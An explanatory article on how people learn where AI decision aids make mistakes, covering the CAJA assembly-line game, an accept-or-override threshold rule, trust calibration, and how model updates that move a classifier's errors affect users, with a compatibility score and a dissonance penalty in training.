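# How people learn where an AI system fails, and work around its errors

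## What an error boundary is and when it pays to override

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A doctor may see a risk score before discharging a patient, and a judge may see one before setting bail. Some of the advice is wrong, and someone who uses the same system for weeks may notice which cases it gets wrong. They can then ignore the advice on those cases, or change what they give the system so that it makes fewer mistakes. Research on how people learn this draws on machine learning and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

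In *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014) built a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) from the records of 793 hospital visits. It estimates each patient's probability of returning to hospital within 30 days. The researchers considered a follow-up programme that would cost $1,300 per patient and cut readmissions by 35%. Since a readmission cost $13,679 on average, the programme would pay for itself for patients whose probability of readmission exceeds about 27%, so the classifier recommends enrolling only those patients.

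There is good reason to let a doctor make the final decision. On later visits, the classifier scored a patient who came back higher than one who did not only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), who also had people learn a classifier's errors in a simulated factory, describe such work as a repeating cycle. A case arrives, the system recommends an action, the person decides, and a reward follows that depends on whether the decision was right and what it took to make. The person learns from this reward. In a real hospital this feedback is weak, because the outcome can take up to a month to learn and the programme itself alters it for anyone who enrols. Nearly half the readmissions in the later visits that Bayati and colleagues studied were to other hospitals, and the discharging doctor might never hear of them.

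### The error boundary and the decision boundary

For a case *x*, the system makes a recommendation *h(x)*. The error boundary is a function *f* that takes the pair (*x*, *h(x)*) and returns "right" or "wrong", dividing the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. It is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which divides cases by the label the system gives them.

A small case shows the difference. Bansal and colleagues imagine a classifier that errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. Such a pattern could arise if low blood pressure were what really put patients at risk while the classifier went by age alone:

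| Patient | Recommendation *h(x)* | Right decision | Error boundary *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high blood pressure | Enrol | Do not enrol | Wrong |
| Older, low blood pressure | Enrol | Enrol | Right |
| Younger, high blood pressure | Do not enrol | Do not enrol | Right |
| Younger, low blood pressure | Do not enrol | Enrol | Wrong |

The decision boundary here separates older from younger patients, so describing it takes only one feature, but describing the error boundary takes two. A doctor could know the classifier's rule perfectly and still have no idea where it fails, because that also depends on the truth about the patients. A doctor could also learn from experience which patients the classifier is likely to get wrong without realizing that it looks only at age.

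The doctor's mental model, *m*, is their guess, for each case, about whether the system will be right. They can base this guess only on the features they can see, which may differ from the classifier's. The doctor may know that a patient skips medication when this is not in the electronic record, while the classifier may use trends in test results that the doctor has not looked up. Errors that follow a simple rule in the classifier's features can therefore look random to the doctor. The guess may be a probability rather than a yes or no, and it may also take into account the system's recommendation and reported confidence.

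Real systems have weak regions like this, though with blurred edges. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, tested a readmission model on 21,081 discharges from a Taiwanese hospital. By the same pairwise measure as above, the model ranked patients correctly 82.5% of the time among those going home and 53.9% among those going to a care facility. It also did worse for patients aged 65 and over (75.1%) than for younger ones (86.1%). No clinician saw the scores, so none could learn where the model was weak. A nurse who had learned this would have had good reason to give the score little weight for patients going to a facility. But poor ranking within a group does not make every recommendation for that group wrong.

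### Four outcomes

The person can accept the recommendation or override it, which means rejecting it and deciding by other means. Since the recommendation is either right or wrong, there are four possibilities:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | Correct decision, no effort | False accept: a wrong decision |
| **Override** | False override: wasted effort, and perhaps a new mistake | Correct override: a chance to get it right |

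People make both errors, but not equally often. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In about a third of cases, the person's own answer differed from the AI's. In these disputes, people kept their own answer 66% of the time when the AI was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The gap of 14 percentage points, a rough measure of how well they told good advice from bad, is small. Because the AI was right in most disputes, false overrides outnumbered false accepts in them by about five to one.

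The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but the person disagreed with it in only 13%, so in roughly a tenth of all cases both began with the same wrong answer. Trusting one's own judgement doesn't help in those cases, but knowing where the system tends to fail might.

### When to accept

Accepting a recommendation that is probably wrong can be better than overriding it, because deciding unaided takes effort and people make mistakes too. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) use a simple model of this choice. A correct final decision adds 1 to the score and a wrong one subtracts β, where β is at least 1. Overriding subtracts λ for the person's time and effort, and the person then decides correctly with probability *a*. Accepting takes no effort.

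Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is right. Accepting earns 1 with probability *p* and loses β otherwise, so on average:

value of accepting = *p* − (1 − *p*)β = (1 + β)*p* − β

Overriding works the same way with the person's accuracy in place of the system's, less the effort:

value of overriding = *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ = (1 + β)*a* − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when the first quantity is no smaller than the second. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing by 1 + β gives the threshold:

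**accept when *p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)**

The quantity 1 + β is the gap in value between a right decision and a wrong one, so λ/(1 + β) is the penalty for effort relative to that gap. With no penalty for effort, the person should accept advice only when the system is at least as accurate as they are. As the penalty grows, it makes sense to accept advice from a system somewhat less accurate than they are.

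Suppose a doctor who reads the full chart decides correctly 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9), a wrong decision loses as much as a right one gains (β = 1), and the effort of reading the chart subtracts half that amount (λ = 0.5). The threshold is 0.9 − 0.5/2 = 0.65. If a recommendation has a 70% chance of being right, accepting it is worth 0.4 and overriding it is worth 0.3, so the doctor should accept. At 60%, accepting is worth 0.2, so the doctor should read the chart. If a wrong decision loses five times as much (β = 5), the threshold rises to about 0.82, and the doctor should read the chart at 70% too. With β back at 1, the threshold is 0.55 for a doctor who is right 80% of the time and 0.75 for one who is always right.

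The same arithmetic puts a price on knowing the error boundary. Go back to the four groups of patients, and suppose that the two groups the classifier gets wrong hold 10% of patients each and the other two hold 40% each. The classifier is then right 80% of the time. A doctor who knows only that overall figure will accept every recommendation, and will average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per patient. A doctor who knows *f* accepts for four patients in five and reads the chart for the fifth, which averages 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. (With only two labels, a doctor who was certain of *f* could do better still by reversing the recommendation. The model leaves this out, and few users are ever so sure.)

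Learning only part of an error boundary can do harm. Suppose a doctor has noticed several bad recommendations for older patients and now reads every older patient's chart. This doctor averages 0.45, which is worse than if they had never noticed a pattern, because the classifier was right about four in five of those patients and the doctor still misses its errors on young patients with low blood pressure.

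The rule makes assumptions that will often fail in practice. It assumes the person is equally accurate on every case, but a patient who is hard for the classifier may also be hard for the doctor, and then overriding gains less than the formula predicts. It also assigns the same penalty, β, to every mistake. By Bayati and colleagues' figures, enrolling a patient who would have stayed well wastes $1,300, while failing to enrol one who would have been readmitted forgoes about $3,500 in expected savings. A doctor should therefore want more certainty before accepting "do not enrol" than before accepting "enrol". *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an older criterion that separates the two kinds of mistake. It weighs the person's misses and false alarms against the machine's, but it is meant for deciding which of them should have the task, whereas here the person decides whether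 to override in each case.

Bansal and colleagues assume that the user takes the system's stated confidence as *p*, which is reasonable if the system is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%. Where stated confidence is a poor guide, the user has to estimate *p* from a mental model of the system. Their example is a Tesla driver who learns when to override the Autopilot based on the road, the sun's glare and the weather. They add that routinely accepting high-confidence outputs can be dangerous in practice, because conditions change and a system can fail in unexpected ways.

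### Changing the input instead

A person who overrides the system discards its output. The alternative is input adaptation, in which the person changes the input so that the system errs less, and then uses the output. A doctor who has noticed that the classifier does badly on patients with out-of-date blood tests could order a new test and run the classifier again.

The threshold model can be extended to input adaptation. If adapting the input costs κ and raises the system's chance of being right from *p* to *p*′, it beats accepting the original recommendation when (1 + β)(*p*′ − *p*) is greater than κ. With β = 1, a new test that costs 0.1 and raises the chance from 60% to 85% makes the recommendation worth 0.6, compared with 0.2 for accepting the original and 0.3 for reading the chart. So adapting the input can be the best choice even where overriding beats accepting. But it requires a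 more detailed mental model than overriding does, because the user must know what change would move the case across the error boundary, not just that the case lies on the wrong side.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) describes a music recommender that listeners could steer with descriptive words. A narrow term such as "Merseybeat" worked better than a broad one such as "oldies", but a listener would be unlikely to guess this without some idea of how the system matched artists.

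Strategic classification is a different problem, in which people change their features to win a label they do not deserve. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of parents who fill an attic with unread books because a school's admissions classifier counts the books in the home.

### Origins in human factors

Engineers worried about false accepts and false overrides long before machine-learned classifiers were common. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

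Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. It has high functional specificity when it differs between the machine's parts and modes, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in the machine's ability from one situation to the next. The doctor who accepted everything because the classifier was right 80% of the time had well-calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but that trust lacked the specificity that a mental model of the error boundary provides case by case.

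This research took the term "mental model" from psychology and the study of interfaces. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) still uses this distinction for AI writing assistants. Knowing when a system makes mistakes is different from both, though a structural model may help a person work it out.

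Their experiment also bears on whether people learn much from use alone. They gave 62 people the music recommender for five days, and half of them first got an extra 15 minutes of explanation of how it worked. That half understood the system better both at the start and at the end, and neither group's understanding changed significantly in between. But the group without the extra explanation grew more confident in its understanding, from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The recommender gave no reasons for its choices, and music has no right answer to check them against, so these listeners had less to learn from than a doctor who eventually hears which patients came back.

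## The assembly-line game: learning where a simulated classifier fails

Unlike the music listeners, players of the factory game that Bansal and colleagues designed see the result of their choice after every round, and gain or lose money by it. If people can learn an error boundary from experience at all, they should be able to do so here. The researchers also varied the boundary to see which kinds people learn quickly and which they fail to learn.

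### The game and its payoffs

In the game, called CAJA, box-like objects move along an assembly line and the player labels each one "defective" or "not defective". A simulated AI named Marvin recommends a label, which the player can accept or override by pressing a "compute" button that always finds the right label. Players can see a few features of each object, such as its colour, shape and size. Marvin may also use features they can't see, such as the contents.

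CAJA assigns the correct labels at random, so practice doesn't help a player tell a defective object from a sound one. Only Marvin's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Bansal (2021) explains this design in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a dissertation that describes the game in more detail. In a real workplace, researchers have little control over where an AI errs, and a study of experts may end up measuring how much each expert already knew. With random labels, every player starts equally ignorant, and the compute button makes them all equally good at the task, so differences in score should come from how well they have learned when to trust Marvin.

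The payoffs imitate a high-stakes decision, in which a mistake costs much more than a success earns:

| | Marvin right | Marvin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| **Compute** | 0 | 0 |

Pressing compute is free, but a player who presses it when Marvin was right gives up the 4 cents that accepting would have earned.

The players labelled 100 objects. They knew the payoffs, and they knew that Marvin was right 80% of the time. Neither fact is worth anything by itself, because accepting every recommendation earns, on average,

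0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents,

which is also what a player gets by computing every time. Accepting breaks even when 4*p* = 16(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.8, which is the acceptance threshold for a person who never errs when β = 4 and λ = 1. To make money, a player has to find a group of objects on which Marvin does better than its average, accept those, and compute the rest. Someone who knew the error boundary exactly would accept the 80 good recommendations and earn $3.20.

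Bansal and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They hired 25 workers for each version of the game, paid them an average of $20 an hour, and discarded the data of the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not really playing.

### How one worker found the pattern

The researchers tracked learning by measuring regret, the difference between what someone who knew the error boundary would have earned in a round and what the worker earned. A false accept has a regret of 16 cents and a false override has a regret of 4 cents. Average regret was highest early in the game and in rounds when Marvin was wrong. It fell as the game went on, and Bansal reports that regret converged to zero for most workers.

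To see what an individual might have been thinking, the researchers also went through one worker's log. In this worker's game, the objects had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong only about small circles. Early on, the worker accepted Marvin's label for a small red circle and lost 16 cents. They then began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting his labels for small blue ones, and lost money on three of those before overriding them too. After accepting one more small red circle, they overrode Marvin on every small circle of either colour and made no more mistakes. Most of their wrong decisions came before round 45.

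Those five false accepts lost 80 cents, as much as 20 correct accepts earn. They happened even though the boundary takes two words to describe, the classifier's errors were perfectly regular, and feedback was immediate.

The relapse on the small red circle suggests that the worker was remembering two separate exceptions and had not yet seen that one rule covered both. But the researchers inferred this from button presses, and a moment's inattention would have produced the same presses.

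Bansal and colleagues distinguish two ways a mental model can be partly right. An over-fitted model misses some of the AI's errors, as when the worker overrode only small red circles. An over-general model includes cases the AI gets right, as when a player overrides all small shapes. A model can have both faults. At one stage in the log, the worker seems to have been overriding red circles of any size, which includes large red circles, where Marvin is right, and leaves out small blue circles, where it is wrong.

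A player with an over-fitted model loses 16 cents for each error they miss, while a player with an over-general model gives up only 4 cents for each good recommendation they reject. A player who is unsure how far a region extends should therefore usually override. But an over-general model is harder to notice, because computing pays nothing whether or not Marvin was right, so the score doesn't show players that they are overriding too much.

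To check workers' beliefs more directly, the researchers in Bansal's study also asked them to describe when they thought Marvin was wrong. They graded the descriptions as correct, partial, unsure or wrong without looking at the workers' scores. Workers with correct descriptions scored highest, followed by those with partial ones, and those who were unsure or wrong scored lowest. More attentive people would probably do better on both measures, so this doesn't prove that knowing when Marvin failed raised workers' scores, but it does show that many high scorers could describe when he failed.

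### Simple and complicated boundaries

The parsimony of an error boundary is how simply one can describe it. To measure this, the researchers write each boundary as a logical formula. A literal is one feature with one value, such as "red". A conjunction joins literals with "and", as in "red and square". A boundary is one conjunction or several joined by "or", and it is less parsimonious the more conjunctions and literals it has.

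Bansal and colleagues compared a boundary with one conjunction ("red and square") to a boundary with two ("red and square, or small and circle"). Some features are easier to notice than others, so they varied the features across workers while keeping the boundary's form the same. One worker might get "red and square" and another "blue and circle". Workers facing two conjunctions earned less.

They also varied the task's dimensionality, the number of features describing each object, from two to seven. Scores generally fell as they added features, even though the extra features had nothing to do with Marvin's errors. The researchers counted only the last 50 rounds, in which a perfect player would average $1.60. With three to six features and a single conjunction of two literals, average scores ranged from roughly $0.70 to $1.40. A player who had learned nothing could expect zero, so workers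 had learned a good deal in all of these conditions.

Both changes should make learning harder because each increases the number of possible boundaries. If each feature has two possible values, there are 12 different conjunctions of two literals with three features and 84 with seven. If the boundary may consist of two such conjunctions, there are 66 possible pairs with three features and 3,486 with seven. A second conjunction also means the player sees fewer examples of each kind of mistake. If Marvin makes 20 mistakes in 100 rounds, the player sees about ten of each kind instead of 20 of one.

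Scores went up when the researchers kept to a single conjunction and added literals to it, up to six. This does not fit their definition of parsimony, under which "small and red and square" is less parsimonious than "red and square" and so should have been harder to learn. They attribute the higher scores to the errors becoming more specific.

In an extreme case, Marvin's errors would be defined by a conjunction of six literals, which covers only two of the 128 objects that seven two-valued features can form. If those two objects still account for a fifth of all rounds, they appear often enough for a player to memorise them. If they appear no more often than the others, Marvin is almost never wrong and accepting everything is nearly perfect play. Either way, a player could do well without working out the six-part rule. The evidence for parsimony therefore comes from the number of separate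 regions, and it doesn't show that a short description is always easier to learn than a long one.

### When the errors are not regular

In the games so far, Marvin was always wrong inside the region the formula describes and never wrong outside it. Real systems' errors don't follow such a clean rule. Bansal and colleagues call this departure stochasticity and give three sources for it. A learning algorithm may favor a simpler model even though it gets a few borderline cases wrong. The person, like the doctor without the classifier's data, may not see the features that the errors depend on. And the outcome may be partly random, or depend on things that nobody recorded.

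The researchers set stochasticity with two numbers, the chance that Marvin is wrong about an object outside the region and the chance that it is wrong about one inside. Errors are one-sided if they happen only inside the region and two-sided if they also happen outside it. All these games used three features and a conjunction of two literals. The payoffs imply how much a player earns on average by accepting in each place:

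| Chance of error outside, inside | Accepting outside | Accepting inside | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | +4 cents | −16 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0, 0.85 | +4 cents | −13 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0, 0.7 | +4 cents | −10 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0.15, 0.85 | +1 cent | −13 cents | Stayed near 50% |

In all four games, the best policy is to accept outside the region and compute inside it. Workers got better at this in the three one-sided games but hardly improved in the two-sided game.

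The researchers add that one-sided stochasticity made it harder for workers to trust Marvin. In the game with a 0.7 chance of error, for example, fewer than half of the workers accepted in rounds when Marvin turned out to be right. Whether that was a failure depends on where those objects lay. Inside the error region, accepting loses 10 cents on average, so a worker who computed there was playing well, even in the three rounds out of ten when Marvin was right.

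The two-sided result is the most striking in the study, but it has more than one possible cause. One is that players had less to gain from learning the region, because accepting outside it now earns 1 cent on average instead of 4. If Marvin is still right 80% of the time overall, the region can hold only about 7 objects in 100, and a player who knows it perfectly earns about 93 cents in the whole game, compared with $3.20 when the errors are regular. Workers who gave up and pressed compute every time were therefore not losing much money.

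Another cause is poor evidence. Under the same assumption, about 14 of Marvin's 20 mistakes fall outside the region, so most of the errors a player sees don't fit the pattern. Players also can't easily discover that accepting Marvin's answers outside the region is worthwhile, because its accuracy there is 85% and the break-even point is 80%. Even a player who accurately recorded the results for 80 such objects would have an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 85% from 80% with any confidence.

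In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each recommendation, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it, and depended heavily on the latest result.

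One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compare, the delta rule, has this property. After each result, the person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the aid was right or towards 0 if it was wrong. If a CAJA player correctly believes that Marvin is right 85% of the time outside the region, and the fraction is 10%, a single error lowers the estimate to 76.5%. That is below the break-even point of 80%, and it takes two correct recommendations to bring the estimate back above it. Any fraction over about 6% is enough for one error to push this player's estimate below break-even. Such a player would keep switching between accepting and computing, even though their estimate was never far from Marvin's true accuracy.

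Neither cause makes the failure disappear. A player who knew the region would make the choice that turned out right in about 85% of rounds, while the workers stayed near 50%. Bansal also reports scores as a share of what the optimal policy would earn, which adjusts for the smaller sum at stake, and scores in the two-sided game were still much lower than in the others. But this adjustment doesn't correct for workers having less reason to try when less money is at stake. And if the optimal policy foresees each individual mistake, it would earn $3.20 at 80% accuracy, and a player who knew the region perfectly would earn only 29% of that.

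An experiment could separate the two causes by multiplying all the payoffs by four. Accepting outside the region would again earn 4 cents on average, and the pattern would be as hard to see as before.

The distinction may matter less to a designer than to a psychologist, because two-sided errors make a system less useful even to someone who has nothing left to learn about it. If Marvin were right only 25% of the time, but always on the same recognisable objects, a player who had learned which objects those were would earn $1.00 over 100 rounds. That is slightly more than the 93 cents available from the two-sided Marvin that is right 80% of the time. The much less accurate Marvin earns the player more only because computing is free and never wrong.

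Bansal and colleagues advise developers to aim for simple, regular error boundaries and to drop features that help neither the machine nor the person. Between two classifiers of similar accuracy, they would choose the one whose errors are less random. If the classifier with less random errors is somewhat less accurate, the developer has to estimate how many extra mistakes people would make with the other one, but a small loss of accuracy will often be worth it. They also warn that simplifying a boundary may make the errors more random. A tool that recorded the errors seen so far might let users cope with a more complicated boundary. The game supports this advice only indirectly, because the researchers generated Marvin's errors by formula rather than by training a classifier.

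### How far the results reach

The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which affects every figure above. Some filter is reasonable, because crowdsourced studies attract people who click at random. But the researchers filtered on the score, which they were also measuring, so they must have removed some honest players who tried to find the pattern and failed. If scores follow a bell curve, cutting the lowest quarter raises the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The finding that regret converges to zero for "most" workers also refers to most of the three-quarters who were left. Strickland and colleagues used a safer filter, excluding 20 of their 260 students for signs of not engaging with the question, such as long runs of identical answers or leaving the slider at its default more than half the time.

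The cut's effect on comparisons between games is harder to guess. The lowest quarter may be mostly random clickers in an easy game but include more people who were trying in a hard one. If so, the cut made the hard games look easier than they were, and the true effects of complexity and stochasticity are larger than the reported ones. About 19 workers remained in each condition, so small differences between neighbouring conditions mean little.

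Few researchers have tried the comparison again. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI error. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a larger experiment on a related question, gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on easier or harder tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured how much people used the AI after seeing it fail, and the paper leaves to future work whether some patterns of failure are easier to learn. The findings on parsimony and stochasticity still come largely from the one game.

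The game is also easier than most work in several ways. Its objects have a handful of features, each with an obvious name and a few possible values. A radiologist looking at a scan has no such list and has to work out which features exist before asking which ones go with errors. Players also see the outcome immediately after each of the 100 rounds, and the system errs often enough to give them plenty of examples. If the system erred once in 100 cases, a player would need about 2,000 rounds to see as many mistakes as a CAJA player sees in one game.

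Players of CAJA also lose the same 16 cents whether they pass a defective object or reject a sound one. People may respond differently to the two mistakes. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) examined this in a simulated drone task, because earlier studies had found that an aid's misses and false alarms had unequal effects on how people depended on it.

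The largest omission is the player's own knowledge. A nurse who sees a low risk score for a patient who is plainly ill can distrust the score without having learned the classifier's error boundary. In CAJA, nothing about an object can make a label look wrong, so players can rely only on their experience with Marvin. Bansal accepts that mental models matter less where a person can quickly check a recommendation, or becomes so skilled that the machine has nothing to add. Expertise could also make an error boundary easier to learn, since a doctor may have good guesses about which patients would confuse a classifier, or harder, if those guesses are wrong. The game's compute button is always right, but real people can be correct to override a system and still get the answer wrong. Feedback on their final decision then doesn't make clear whether overriding was the mistake.

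## Replacing the classifier after its users have learned its errors

What players learn about Marvin in CAJA stays true until the game ends. Users of real systems can't count on this, because developers retrain and replace models. Hatherley (2025) explains in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that a model trained on old data can get worse when a hospital changes its record software or a wealthier population moves into the area. A new version can fix this, but it may fail on cases where users have learned to trust the old one.

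### An update halfway through the game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, used the game to see what happens to people in this position. Workers labelled 150 objects for the usual payoffs. Marvin was right 80% of the time until round 75, when the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time. The workers were in three groups, which differed in where the new Marvin made its mistakes. For example:

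| Group | Errors before the update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Same boundary | Blue squares | Blue squares, but fewer errors |
| Compatible boundary | Blue squares | Small blue squares |
| Incompatible boundary | Blue squares | Small red circles |

Workers earned more after a compatible update than they would have with the old Marvin, but less after an incompatible one, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their performance fell when the incompatible update changed where Marvin made errors, then levelled off again as they learned the new boundary.

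The comparison with the old Marvin is the weaker part of this result, because the researchers extrapolated rather than measured what workers would have earned without an update. Workers who kept the old version might have kept improving after round 75, or they might have grown bored. The difference between the compatible and incompatible groups doesn't depend on this estimate. Both groups got a Marvin that was right 85% of the time and whose errors took three features to describe, so they differed mainly in whether those errors were new.

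The payoffs show how much a new set of errors can cost. Before the update, a player who knows that Marvin fails on blue squares earns 3.2 cents a round on average. Suppose this player doesn't notice the update and carries on as before. If the update is compatible, they still earn 3.2 cents, because everything they accept is still right. They only miss the extra money they could now make on large blue squares. If the update moves all of Marvin's errors elsewhere, they compute the labels of 20 blue squares in every 100 objects for nothing and accept the other 80 recommendations, of which 15 are wrong. That earns

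65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents per 100 rounds,

or 0.2 cents a round.

A player who knew the new boundary perfectly would earn 3.4 cents a round, 0.2 cents more than before the update. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the extra earnings would total 15 cents, less than the 16 cents lost on a single false accept. So the incompatible update could hardly have raised workers' earnings in this experiment, however quickly they adapted. The worker who made five false accepts while learning about small circles lost 80 cents, which would take 400 rounds to earn back at an extra 0.2 cents a round.

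With enough rounds, though, the gains from even an incompatible update make up for the losses it first causes. Whether users get that many rounds depends on how soon the next update arrives. Hatherley describes systems that developers update continuously as new data come in, and their users might never have enough time with one version.

Relearning is also likely to be slower outside the game, where people often wait longer to find out whether a recommendation was right. Hatherley adds that even experts often can't tell why a new version answers differently from the old one, a problem the paper calls update opacity. They then have to decide whether a changed recommendation is an improvement or a new mistake, and may assume the latest version is right.

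### Measuring compatibility

An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if it introduces no errors on cases where the user trusts the system. Write *h*₁ for the old model and *h*₂ for the new one, and let *m*(*x*) be true when the user trusts the system on case *x*. The definition requires that, for every *x*:

if *m*(*x*) is true and *h*₁(*x*) is right, then *h*₂(*x*) is right.

A developer with thousands of users can't easily track what each of them believes about the classifier's errors. Global compatibility is a stricter condition that doesn't depend on those beliefs. It requires the new classifier *h*₂ to be right on every input *x* that the old classifier *h*₁ gets right, so a globally compatible update is locally compatible with every possible mental model.

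Few updates manage this, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

***C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right**

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of their paper, gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a readmission classifier on elderly patients. The classifier is right 95% of the time, and the developer replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

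Suppose the old model makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients. All of them are in a group of 100 younger patients, and the doctor has learned to read all 100 charts. The doctor makes the right decision from a chart 90% of the time, and so gets 10 of these patients wrong. They accept the other 900 recommendations, which are all correct. The new model makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients, whose charts the doctor doesn't read. The score is 930/950, or about 0.98.

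The table compares this update with another that has the same accuracy and the same score. In the last row, the 20 new errors fall within the group of younger patients, on people the old model got right:

| Model | Model's errors | Doctor's wrong decisions | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 10 | |
| New, errs on elderly patients | 20 | 30 | 0.98 |
| New, errs on patients whose charts the doctor reads | 20 | 10 | 0.98 |

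If the new model makes its errors on elderly patients, the doctor's accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, which is lower than the new model's accuracy alone. The other update does no harm, because it is locally compatible with what this doctor believes. Both updates get the same compatibility score, because the score doesn't depend on which patients the doctor trusts the model with.

A score of 0.98 is the lowest these two models could have. The new model makes 20 errors, so at most 20 of the 950 cases the old model got right can become errors. The score reaches 0 only if the new model fails on every case the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but here all the errors are new and the score is 0.98. In general, the score can't fall below 1 − *e*₂/*a*₁, where *e*₂ is the new model's error rate and *a*₁ is the old model's accuracy. A score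 of 0.98 could therefore be excellent for a mediocre new model even though it is the worst possible result for a very accurate one.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues noticed this problem in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) and proposed reporting a second measure alongside the score. This measure, backward error compatibility, is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the doctor's case it is 0, which gives a much better warning than the score does.

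Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on a few kinds of case falls sharply. Srivastava and colleagues simulated an update to a program that reads printed characters. They trained the new version on five times as much data, but swapped a quarter of the labels between characters that people easily confuse, such as the digit 0 and the letter o. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and the new version still got right 89% of the characters the old one had read correctly. But its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Someone who had learned to trust the old version with zeros would be in the same position as the doctor.

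### How compatible ordinary updates are

To find out how often ordinary retraining causes such problems, Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, without trying to make them compatible. They did this for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The middle columns give the chance that the classifier ranks a random pair of cases correctly, the same measure as for the readmission models:

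| Classifier and task | Old model's ranking | New model's ranking | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network, mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

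Every new classifier ranked cases better than the old one but introduced many new errors. The new mortality classifier scored 0.40, which means it was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one got right.

Such a low score is hard to reconcile with a gain in accuracy. A new classifier that fails on 60% of the old one's successes can be more accurate only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. The table reports ranking, which doesn't depend on where the classifier draws the line between "will die" and "will survive", but the compatibility score does depend on that line. Some of the new errors may therefore come from a shift in the line, which a developer could correct without retraining.

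The jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is also larger than in many real updates. But new errors appear even without new data. Srivastava and colleagues trained logistic regression twice on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random starting point and the order of the records. The compatibility score averaged 94.5%, so on average the second model misclassified about one in 18 of the cases the first had classified correctly.

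The models had low confidence on most of the cases that changed. On some, however, a model had been highly confident, and a user who relies on stated confidence would be unlikely to check those. When the researchers compared more pairs of models, nearly all the changes came from the same 40% or so of the test cases. A developer could therefore find many of the fragile cases before release by retraining the model several times.

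### A penalty for new errors

Training adjusts a classifier to minimise a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. A common choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. This calculation doesn't include the old model's predictions, so training the new model gives no extra weight to cases the old one got right.

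Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

***L*c = *L* + λc × *D***

Here *L* is the ordinary loss on a case, and *D* equals *L* if the old model got the case right and 0 otherwise. λc sets how much weight the developer gives to compatibility, and is unrelated to the penalty for effort in the acceptance rule. A case the old model got right counts twice as much in training as one it got wrong when λc = 1, and five times as much when λc = 4.

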